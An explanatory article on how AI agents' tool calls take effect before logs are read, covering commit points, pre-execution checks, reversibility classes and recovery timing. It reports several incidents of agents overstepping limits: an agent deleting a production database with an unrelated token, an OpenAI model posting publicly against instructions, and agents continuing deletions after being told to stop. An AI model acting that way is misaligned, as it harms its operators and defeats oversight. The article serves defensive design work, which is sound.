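# Irreversible actions by AI agents: why harm can be done before anyone reads the log, and how review can come earlier

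## From a model's decision to an effect in the world

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, usually over many steps. Agents edit code, send email, change database records and run commands on rented servers. Many of these actions take effect within seconds, and some cannot be undone. Organisations that run agents generally log what the agents do, and a person or another model can examine the log after an action has taken effect, which is called post-hoc review. Whether reviewers can prevent harm or only explain it depends mostly on timing, which depends on how an action gets from the model's output to the outside world.

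Chatbots largely avoid the problem. If someone asks a chatbot which of their old files are safe to delete and it names the wrong one, the file still exists, and the reader can check the answer, disagree with it or ignore it. An agent with access to the same files could make the same mistake and delete the file before anyone had read its output. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call the chatbot's mistake an informational failure and the agent's an operational failure, whose effects last beyond the conversation. Both systems may use the same model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the difference to the software around the model: without a loop, the system answers once and stops, and without tools, the model cannot alter anything outside its own window.

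### One tool call, start to finish

The software surrounding the model, called the harness, is ordinary code that receives the model's requests, runs them and returns the results. A tool call is a single request to do something, such as run a command or delete a record.

A fictional company pays for cloud storage it no longer needs. On a Friday afternoon, an employee tells an agent to tidy the account and delete whatever is unused. The account includes a volume (a virtual disk rented from a cloud provider) labeled `old-exports`, which no server has used for eleven weeks. The volume holds the only copy of the company's scanned invoices. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical, in which an agent clearing disk space misreads the word "active" in a folder name and deletes a database's only live restore points, using a command that is valid and within its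 permissions.

The deletion goes like this.

1. The model writes a request. The harness has sent it the employee's instruction, a list of tools and the results of earlier calls, including an inventory of volumes. The reply contains a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool, `delete_volume`, and an argument, `old-exports`. Nothing outside has changed yet. "The model never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's documentation for its Claude models.
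2. The harness checks permissions. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions drawn mostly from one desktop harness that the author built, treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". A permission layer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. Here the employee has given the agent the right to delete volumes, since the task needs it, and the call passes.
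3. The call runs. The harness sends the deletion request to the cloud provider, with credentials showing that it comes from the company's account.
4. The outside system changes. The provider accepts the credentials and deletes the volume.
5. The result returns. The harness adds the provider's confirmation to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which can now request the next deletion. If the connection drops at the wrong moment there may be no confirmation. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) labels such an outcome "unknown": the harness has no authoritative answer, although in the world the volume either exists or it doesn't.
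6. The harness stores a log entry. In Joshi's scheme it writes a call with side effects to the log before step 3 and adds the result later, so that a crash in between still leaves a trace.
7. Someone may read the log, perhaps on Monday morning, perhaps when the accountant goes looking for an invoice.

Steps 1 to 6 then repeat until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message. Engineers call this cycle the agent loop, and the whole sequence of steps in one task is the agent's trajectory. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls between a user's message and the closing reply. One reply from the model can also contain several tool calls, so the harness may receive six deletions at once. The employee may see only the closing message, such as "I removed six unused volumes".

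### The commit point

The commit point in that sequence is the moment after which an action has taken effect outside the agent's own workspace. The *Cordon* paper (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), about a system that holds agents' actions back for checking, defines this more precisely as the point when a side effect becomes durable or externally visible, beyond what the harness can automatically roll back. An edit to a scratch copy of a file commits only when the harness moves it into the real workspace, and a message or request to an outside service commits when the harness sends it.

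By that definition, `old-exports` passes its commit point in step 3, when the harness sends the request. The provider may act on it only a few milliseconds later, in step 4, but sending the request is the last event the harness controls.

A committed action can sometimes be reversed. Some providers keep deleted data for a while, so a person can still recover a deleted volume even though the harness cannot. An action can also commit even if the task never finishes. If the agent crashes after the third of six deletions, the task has failed, but three volumes have still been deleted.

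### Where a check could stand

Chen and colleagues sort existing safeguards into five groups by when each one allows or blocks an effect. The table applies the five groups to the storage example and adds the provider's own controls.

| Place | What it could look like here | Can it stop the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model plans | Training or instructions steer the model away from deleting data it has not inspected | Yes, if the model complies |
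| At the tool call, between steps 1 and 3 | A rule, a person or a second model examines `delete_volume old-exports` | Yes |
| During execution | A sandbox, which limits what a running command can reach, keeps the volume out of range | Yes, the attempt fails |
| Before release | The harness holds all six deletions and examines them together at the end | Yes |
| At the provider, in step 4 | A lock on the volume makes the provider refuse | Yes, the attempt fails |
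| After the effect | A person or a model reads the log | No |

The earlier a check comes, the less information the reviewer has. At the tool call, a reviewer has the name of a volume and perhaps the model's stated reason, and neither reveals the invoices on it. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that diagnoses an outage. It reads server logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a team chat. Each call looks reasonable by itself, and a reviewer can see the leak only by following the key from the logs through the summary to the chat message. Later checks can examine more of the trajectory, but the last check, which can examine all of it, happens after the message has been posted.

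The person who deploys the agent may be unable to add a check at some of these places. Anthropic runs certain tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the customer's software receives the reply, so a check in the customer's harness would usually come too late to stop it. Bolin points out a similar gap in Codex, whose sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Other tools that a user connects have to enforce their own limits.

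Even a check in the right place can be out of date by the time the action runs. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) concerns the interval between an agent's proposal and its commit, when permissions, approvals and targets can change. Suppose the employee approves the deletion at 16:00, a colleague connects `old-exports` to a server at 16:02, and the harness sends the request at 16:03. The approval was sound at 16:00, when nobody was using the disk, but the disk was in use by the time the harness sent the request.

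### Checks that the action waits for

A synchronous check, also called a pre-execution check, must finish before the tool call can run. The harness holds the call until the check returns a verdict, then either runs the call or blocks it. An asynchronous check runs during or after the action, which goes ahead without waiting for the result.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both arrangements, and Anthropic's *Hooks reference* shows that they differ little in practice. A hook is a small program that the harness starts at a fixed moment. In the documentation's example, the model requests `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The harness pauses the call and passes the command to a script, which searches for the text `rm -rf`, finds it and returns "deny". The harness then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If the script had found nothing, it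 would have returned no verdict, and the normal permission rules would have applied.

A developer can also set a hook to run in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait for it. The same script can then receive the same information and correctly return "deny", but this has no effect because the action it would have stopped has already finished.

An intermediate option is a hook that runs after a tool call has finished but holds up the agent's next step. This is post-hoc review of the finished call, but it can still prevent the next one, because a bad verdict can end the agent's turn. In the storage example, such a check after the first deletion would be too late for one volume but might save the other five, provided the model had not requested all six deletions in a single reply.

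Monitoring can also run outside the loop. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this when testing agents, so that the agent gets no feedback from which it could learn that someone is watching. An alert may lead only to closer observation, and the findings don't directly correct the agent's behaviour, although the monitor can trigger a shutdown when the run meets conditions set in advance. A shutdown doesn't reverse the steps the agent has already taken.

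Interrupting an agent may not end the step in progress. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in the harness's non-interactive mode and immediately got the result "aborted before completion". In all three runs, the command still ran to the end and completed its side effect. This was a test of one harness by its own builder, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. It does show that stopping an agent and stopping what the agent has started are separate engineering problems.

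### Why a log is not a barrier

Writing a log entry doesn't make the action wait for someone to read it, even if the harness writes the entry before the call runs, as Joshi's does. In step 6, the log could describe the coming deletion perfectly a second ahead of time, and the volume would still be deleted. He and Yu conclude from their backup example that audit logs provide no prevention.

Logs are useful for reconstructing events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, so that authorised people can later establish and verify what happened. Many logs fall short of that. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor cannot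 tell what happened. A log can also be wrong. In Joshi's test, the recorded result was that a command had been aborted when it had run to completion.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined how well 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts describe these functions. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, 6 the placement of checkpoints and 2 recovery. These documents therefore offer much more on how to find out what an agent did than on how to stop it or repair the result. However, the sample was chosen for its detail, not to be representative, and some controls may exist that no public document describes. Shi and DiFranzo add that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late".

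### When post-hoc review can prevent harm

None of this makes post-hoc review useless. The claim is more limited: **post-hoc review prevents the harm from an action only if that harm is still preventable or repairable when the review ends.**

Call the time between the action and the last moment at which someone can still prevent or undo its harm the review window, W. Let D be the delay before anyone starts to read the log, R the time it takes to read it and reach a verdict, and F the time it takes to act on that verdict. Post-hoc review can then prevent the harm only if

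D + R + F ≤ W.

Suppose the agent deletes `old-exports` at 16:00 on Friday and an engineer opens the log at 9:00 on Monday, so D is 65 hours. She takes one hour to spot the mistake and another to file a recovery request, which brings the total to 67 hours. If the provider keeps deleted volumes for seven days, W is 168 hours and she can recover the invoices. If it keeps them for one day, her request is 43 hours too late. If it keeps nothing and no other copy exists, W is zero, and the invoices are lost even if a faster engineer or a monitoring model reads the log entry within a second.

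The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The reviewer must also recognise the mistake from a log that may lack the relevant fields, and have the authority and means to act.

The condition also applies to the harm, which can be separate from the action. In He and Yu's scenario the old restore points are permanently gone, but the database is still running. The company suffers a loss only if a disk fails before someone makes a new backup. An operator who reads the log that evening can't reverse the deletion but can still prevent the loss by making that backup, so "by then the data is gone" is an incomplete argument against logs. Other harms build up over time. If the agent had instead made a folder of customer records public, a review five hours later couldn't undo the copies strangers had already taken, but it would prevent further copying.

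An organisation can still learn from a log that it reads too late to prevent the harm. An engineer who finds the deletion on Monday, too late to save the invoices, can withdraw the agent's right to delete volumes before its next run.

An operator can make post-hoc review satisfy the inequality only by speeding up the review or lengthening the window. A pre-execution check avoids the inequality because the review ends before the action commits. However, it delays every call it covers, and in a storage clean-up most of those calls are for volumes that nobody needs.

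## What makes an action irreversible

The review window can be anything from zero to months, and an organisation has to know its length before deciding which actions need a check in advance. Whether a command's effect can be undone depends on what the command acts on, which copies exist, who may restore them and who has already seen the result. The command's name isn't enough to tell, so an organisation can't rely on a list of dangerous commands that includes `delete` and `send` but leaves out `edit` and `close`.

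Closing a browser tab is a small example. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put draft text into test pages in three browsers, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. When they reopened the closed tab, a draft in an ordinary text box returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor, the kind with formatting, returned in none of them. If the page had been saving every edit to local storage, all three browsers recovered the draft exactly. The action was the same each time. (The browsers ran under different automation methods, so Safari itself may not be the cause of the difference, and a handful of test pages can't show how often drafts survive in general.)

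### Three requirements for exact restoration

Restoration means returning the affected state exactly to what it was before. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for it:

- **A record.** A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the prior state in full.
- **Authority.** The actor can already write that state back without another person's intervention.
- **No outside observer.** Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

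An audit log may meet the record requirement but not the other two. In the storage example, suppose the provider keeps deleted volumes for a week but only its support staff can restore them. A record exists, but the agent has no authority to use it. An administrator with direct access to the same backup could restore the volume without help, so whether a deletion is reversible can depend on who is trying to reverse it.

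If an action cannot be exactly reversed, a second action may still compensate for it without erasing all its effects. A refund, for example, returns the customer's money, but the bank statement still shows both transactions, and the customer may have missed a rent payment before the refund arrived.

A compensation can differ only slightly from a restoration. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and then deleted it. When the table was an ordinary one, the database returned to its earlier logical state. When the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite also created an internal table to keep count, and this empty table remained after the deletion. Most people would accept the leftover table, so the deletion is a good compensation, but it isn't a restoration.

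### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi turned these distinctions into five classes. They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The last column gives the number of tools in each class.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
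| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | Reading a database row | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The actor writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private file after saving a full copy | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, reaches an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
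| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing available recalls or compensates for it | Sending a message to people outside | Never without explicit authorisation | 115 (21.5%) |

Deleting `old-exports` could fall into any of the last four classes. If the agent can restore a complete snapshot itself, the deletion is R1. If the restored volume has a new identifier and someone has to correct a script that used the old one, the deletion is R2. If recovery requires a request to the provider's staff, it is R3, and if no copy exists, it is R4. The text of the call, `delete_volume old-exports`, is identical in all four cases.

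The classifier, a program that assigns a class to each proposed call, therefore needs the call's arguments as well as the tool's name. It starts from the tool's broadest effect and lowers the class only if the arguments match a narrowly defined safe form. The definition must be narrow because even a database request that begins with `SELECT`, the keyword for reading, may call a function that writes. An unknown tool gets R4. An organisation can also lower the class of any call except a disclosure by promising to save the prior state first. The harness must then confirm the copy before the call runs, or the original class applies again.

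An action in a low class can still have high stakes. A compensable action, for example, can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so Waghmare and Sufi judge reversibility in addition to severity and permission. Their classes also assume that the call does what the agent requested, so they don't cover malfunctioning tools.

### How far to trust the labels

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 have the label R4. Waghmare and Sufi assigned these labels as draft judgments with AI assistance, so the count is not a measured rate of irreversible behaviour.

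Sufi's own review of 150 of the tools gives reason for caution. Sufi declined to rate two for lack of evidence and approved ratings for the other 148, of which 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. The ratings matched 58 of 68 draft labels at the two ends, R0 and R4, but only 17 of 80 in the three classes between. Of the 31 tools with the draft label R1, Sufi kept one at R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4.

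The review deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, which over-represented difficult cases, so its agreement on 75 of 148 ratings (51%) should not be read as overall accuracy. Weighting each class by its share of the 536 tools would put agreement at roughly 74%. The review was also not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved an AI's proposals in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Some proposals were wrong, including one that treated a browser search tool as having no effect even though it has an option that makes it write a file.

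The reasons for disagreement include whether an outsider might observe the change, who can carry out the recovery, and whether a rating should allow for things going wrong. These are all facts about the deployment, which a description of the tool doesn't include. I expect a second reviewer would have the same difficulty.

MCP has a simpler labelling system, in which a developer can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as interacting with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could verify them, and 118 of the results differed from the draft labels. The hints can't express compensation, so they misclassify every R2 tool. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask. An agent following the hints would skip 20 questions that the draft labels require and ask 41 that they don't.

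The classifier applied its rules correctly in all 738 test cases. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the result shows that the software follows the rules but not whether the rules are right.

### A pull request that closing did not undo

Disclosure is the clearest case of an action that a backup cannot reverse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real example involving an internal model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model developed a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It opened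 pull request 287, a public proposal to add its method to the contest's code.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several contestants had already read it and used the method. Six later record entries, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it.

One of the six came from another company's AI agent. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 set a record of 2,930 steps in an experiment where agents could read the contest's current pull requests. According to OpenAI, Opus saw the submission, incorporated its discoveries and credited it. Prime Intellect published its results on 14 May, more than two months before OpenAI's account of 20 July. Prime Intellect also found that its agents combined existing methods well but struggled to invent new ones, and needed other people's records to keep improving. Agents that rely on others' work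 in this way have good reason to use whatever appears in public, including things that someone published by mistake.

Pull request 287 met two of the three requirements, since it had a record and OpenAI had the authority to close it. It failed the remaining one because outside observers had read it, and closing it on GitHub did not change what they knew. Shi and DiFranzo make the same point about rollback in general, which can restore a code repository but cannot make a sent message private again.

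Compensation for a disclosure depends on what the readers learned. If an agent posts a password, the owner can change it so that the posted one no longer works, although someone may have used it first. A research method can't be disabled this way, because it works just as well for everyone who has read it. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts both in R4 when the agent intends to deliver the content to outsiders. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't account for the difference in how much an operator can do afterwards. The scheme is less cautious about incidental disclosure. If changing a record happens to send a notification, the change is classified by whether the record can be restored, and Waghmare and Sufi concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

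Pull request 287 was also fairly harmless for an irreversible action. OpenAI lost control over when to publish a result, and the other contestants gained a useful technique.

### What the classes would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi tested how the classes might work as a gate by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs, without running the agents again. About half the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads, and the rest came from a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They counted approval points, the calls at which a given policy would have paused the run to ask a person.

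The paper's gate tracks the session. Once an agent has read data, the gate classifies any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. The paper compares the gate with a simple read/write rule, which requires confirmation for calls that change something, and a rule that requires confirmation only for high-severity calls.

| Policy | Attack actions it would have paused, of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs |
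|---|---|---|
| High-severity rule | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |

The gate covers 11 more attack actions but causes nine more interruptions. All 11 depend on treating web page fetches as possible leaks, which is reasonable because a web request can carry data out in its URL. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetches as ordinary reads, coverage fell back to 18 of 29. The improvement comes from recognising that a tool labelled as reading can also send data, so it provides little evidence about the five classes as a whole.

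The 29 attacks are also a selection, because the benchmark recorded 47 successful attacks among 949 runs with hostile instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi could not tie 18 of those successes to a particular action. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Waghmare and Sufi had hoped the gate would reduce the number of approvals, but it didn't. Of 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. The replay cannot show how people would have answered those questions, or whether the gate would have prevented any harm.

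### An earlier measure: relative reachability

The idea of scoring reversibility is older than tool-using language models. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, sought to make reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, avoid side effects. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a side effect as a disruption that the agent's objective doesn't require, such as a robot breaking a vase it could have walked around.

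Earlier methods checked whether the agent could still return to its starting state. Under that test any irreversible step earns the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues instead counted how many possible states the agent had put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline for comparison, and |S| is the number of possible states. The sum runs over every state x. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is the probability that the agent ever gets from s to x if it tries as well as it can. Another version discounts each step, so it also penalizes slow recoveries.

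For example, an agent might have access to two folders, invoices and photos, where deletion is permanent. The example has three possible states: both folders exist (A), the invoices are gone (B), or both are gone (C). The baseline is A.

| Current state | Can reach A | Can reach B | Can reach C | Relative reachability penalty | "Can it return to A?" penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
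| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

Deleting the second folder now carries a larger penalty than deleting one. If the agent has a backup of the invoices, it can get from B back to A, so the penalty for B falls to zero.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test environment, it could do this by taking a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt has an incentive to put it back afterwards and let it break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and looked ahead from both to catch delayed effects.

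The agent's total reward is its task reward minus the weighted penalty, so it can still take an irreversible action when the task reward is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs and so would be ruled out by a flat ban on irreversible actions.

They tested the method in small grid worlds and did not claim a complete solution. The method would be hard to apply directly to an agent with a company's cloud account, where nobody can list all the possible states. The formula also gives every state the same weight, so it doesn't account for the only copy of an invoice mattering more than a temporary file. It would miss a disclosure unless the states included what other people know. Designers of later gates that score a call's reversibility before it runs must also decide what to count.

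### How reversibility decays

In the folder example, the penalty for deleting the invoices was zero because a backup existed. Once the provider deletes that backup, the invoices can no longer be restored, even though the agent has done nothing more. An action's reversibility therefore depends on when it is assessed, and it usually declines over time.

Any of the three requirements can lapse. A backup may expire, an administrator may withdraw the permission needed to restore it, or a customer may download the altered file. Less obviously, colleagues may build on the changed state, and restoring the earlier state exactly would then destroy their work.

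Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways for a harness to undo an agent's edit to a text file. In some trials, a second writer changed the file after the agent's edit and before the harness tried to undo it. Each result was the same across four versions of the file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
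| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No restore; work preserved | Agent's edit removed; work preserved |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | No restore; work preserved | No restore; work preserved |

The simplest method always recovered the original file, so it would have passed a test that checked only for the original. In the last row, neither of the safer methods could finish the job, and a person would have to decide what the line should say.

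Databases behave similarly. After an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it, deleting the table restored the database to exactly its earlier state but erased the colleague's row. When the agent changed a value and the harness saved the original, a reverse update restored the original even after a colleague had edited a different row. If the colleague had edited the same row, the reverse update left the colleague's value in place because the agent's value was no longer there.

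In Git, which records successive versions of code, an undo command can hit the wrong target if it is run too late. The documented way to undo a commit (a saved version) is to step back by one. This worked immediately after an ordinary commit. After a colleague had added a commit, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. The command also failed to restore everything when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work. It restored the files but not Git's markers for the unfinished merge. Git commits carry the draft label R1, which therefore needs a condition attached.

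Waghmare and Sufi ran the Git and SQLite tests on 16 scenarios, with two text variants each. They chose the scenarios to probe particular claims about recovery, so the tests cannot measure how often undo fails in practice. The later edits in every test also came one at a time, whereas in a busy system someone may write to a file while the restore is running. They did not test expiring backups or withdrawn permissions.

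In a fictional example that combines these time limits, an agent enters a wrong price in a supplier list at 9:00, and the harness keeps the old version until 9:00 the next day. Anyone with access can simply restore the file until 9:40, when a colleague adds a new supplier. After that, a restore has to preserve the new entry. At 11:00 a customer downloads the list and places an order at the wrong price. The company can still correct the file, but it can only compensate for the order, by honouring the price or apologising.

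The retention setting in this example is 24 hours, but exact restoration without any outside effect was possible only for the first two. An organisation that bases its review window on its backup policy will often overestimate how long it has, because the policy sets only the upper limit.

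## How quickly harm is done and how slowly logs are read

An agent can do a lot of harm long before a backup expires. The amount depends on how fast the agent works and how long people take to stop it. If harm builds up at a steady rate, then

H = min(L, h × (t_detect + t_triage + t_read + t_stop))

H is the harm done before the stop, h is the harm per minute, and L is the total that the agent could destroy or expose. The four delays run in sequence from the first harmful action. Someone or something notices a problem (detecting) and decides that it deserves attention (triaging). A reviewer then works out from the log what is happening (reading), and somebody ends the agent's actions (stopping). In the earlier condition D + R + F ≤ W, D is the time for detecting and triaging, R is the time for reading, and F is the time for stopping the agent and making any repair.

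Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 20 customer records a minute from a table of 3,000. An alert fires after 5 minutes and waits 15 minutes in a queue. An engineer then needs 8 minutes to understand it and 2 more to shut the agent down. By then 600 records are gone. Halving the time the engineer needs to understand the alert would save 80 of them, and halving the wait in the queue would save 150. But if the agent deletes 2,000 records a minute, the table is empty after 90 seconds, and cutting the total delay from 30 minutes to 3 saves no records.

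If deleted records are unrecoverable, a reviewer can save part of the table only by stopping the agent before it deletes the last record at time L/h, which is 150 minutes for the slow agent and 90 seconds for the fast one. If the system keeps each deleted record for a further period U, the reviewer can save the whole table by stopping the agent and restoring the records within U, and can save part of it until U + L/h. With U at one hour, an engineer who stops the slow agent after 30 minutes can restore all 600 deleted records. An engineer who takes 90 minutes can restore only 1,200 of the 1,800 deleted records, because the first 600 have expired.

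A command or an agent can keep running after someone tries to stop it. Joshi's interrupted command ran to completion, and TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a similar problem with a whole agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. It had behaved well on a small test inbox, but in her real one it deleted and archived hundreds of messages while she was telling it to stop. She had already noticed and understood the problem, so almost all the remaining delay was in stopping the agent.

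### Three incidents and a 30-minute review

Three incidents from 2026 give some idea of how quickly harm happens in practice. The table compares each with a hypothetical review that starts as soon as the harm does and reaches a verdict in 30 minutes. A real review would probably take longer if nobody was watching the log.

| Incident | Reported duration | Length of a 30-minute review by comparison | What the review could still prevent |
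|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, a deleted database | 9 seconds | 200 times as long | None of the deletion, though some of the disruption afterwards |
| Claude Code, deleted project files | 103 seconds | About 17 times as long | None of the deletion |
| Meta, exposed internal data | About 2 hours | A quarter as long | Up to three quarters of the exposure time |

### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, two days to recover

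PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live production database on a Friday afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one deletion request. The volume held the production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

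Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and a colleague within ten minutes, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

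PocketOS and Railway both said the data had been restored, after earlier reports, such as Techzine's, that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of it. According to Good Morning America (2026), Crane posted on Sunday that Cooper had "got our data restored within 30 minutes", and Cooper confirmed that Railway had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with him. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that the company recovered the database and that the customer has "all their data". Railway keeps offsite copies in case of events such as a data centre failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

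The recovery is well supported, because Crane had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to flatter the company. The evidence that no data is missing is weaker and comes mainly from Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data came back "apparently in full". Railway's account doesn't explain how anyone combined the recovered database with bookings that customers had entered over the weekend.

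In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, this deletion was hard to recover from (R3) rather than irreversible (R4), because the provider's staff had to reverse it. The lost Saturday was still irreversible. Crane had no good way of knowing on Friday that the deletion could be reversed. A careful operator would have treated it as irreversible, because Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

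Reading the log sooner would have made little difference, because Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes. It then took most of the next two days to get help from someone who could restore the data. It is unclear when Cooper first knew. Crane quoted an early reply from Cooper in the original post but also complained there that Cooper hadn't responded publicly. In a later post, Crane credited Cooper with stepping in "the moment he found out".

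Another Railway customer later found that the same rescue might not apply to a different kind of deletion. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer asked for the same kind of recovery after running a database command that deletes a whole group of tables. The person who replied called the two cases "very different scenarios". Deleting a volume is an event in Railway's infrastructure, for which Railway keeps a snapshot, but this deletion happened inside the customer's database. Deletions that do similar damage to a business can therefore have very different review windows.

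### What the agent did and what the infrastructure allowed

The agent deleted a volume without being asked, using a token that Crane had created for managing web domains. When Crane asked why, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about the cause because the model wrote it afterwards. The agent also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. The rule did not literally cover the deletion, which was a request to Railway rather than a Git command.

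The mistake cost so much because of how the systems around the agent worked:

- **Broad credentials.** The domain token could delete any volume in the account. Crane claims that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed at all. Abdelwahab disputes this and lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. These limits restrict where a token works. Crane wanted one that also restricted what it could do, and for ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists no such option.
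- **No confirmation step.** Both sides agree that Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately. A person deleting it through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, and Railway has since given the programming interface the same delay.
- **Backups deleted with the data.** Crane says that Railway stored the backups on the volume itself. Abdelwahab says that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable. On either account, the customer lost the ability to restore them in the same call.

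PocketOS had also left the token in a file that the agent could read, and its latest usable backup was three months old. If the token had only allowed managing domains, the agent's request would have failed with an error. A badly written script using the same token could have done the same damage, and Abdelwahab notes that Railway's interface treated the request like any other authenticated one.

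### Claude Code: 48,000 files in 103 seconds

The second incident is one developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. He made it in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported it on 25 September 2026. The timing comes from logs he published, according to the Czech news report *AI dostala přístup k počítači* from Centrum.cz. No outside investigator appears to have checked the logs.

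The developer had given the agent eleven repairs to make to software for analysing stock-options data. The agent was to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the last, it had to replace an old test copy of the project. That copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the live project.

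The agent wrote a script to delete the old copy and included a precaution against following symbolic links. The precaution didn't cover junctions, another kind of pointer that works differently, so the script followed them and deleted the contents of the real folders. It removed 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which it was supposed to remove.

That is an average of about 468 live files a second. If the script deleted them evenly, about 4,700 would have been gone by the time someone stopped it after ten seconds. At the same rate, a 30-minute delay would have been long enough to delete more than 840,000 files. The script deleted only 48,218, so the limit in the formula applies and all of them would have been lost.

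Detection was about as good as it could be, because the agent noticed its own error. But when it told the developer, "stop and read this. I broke something," the action had already finished.

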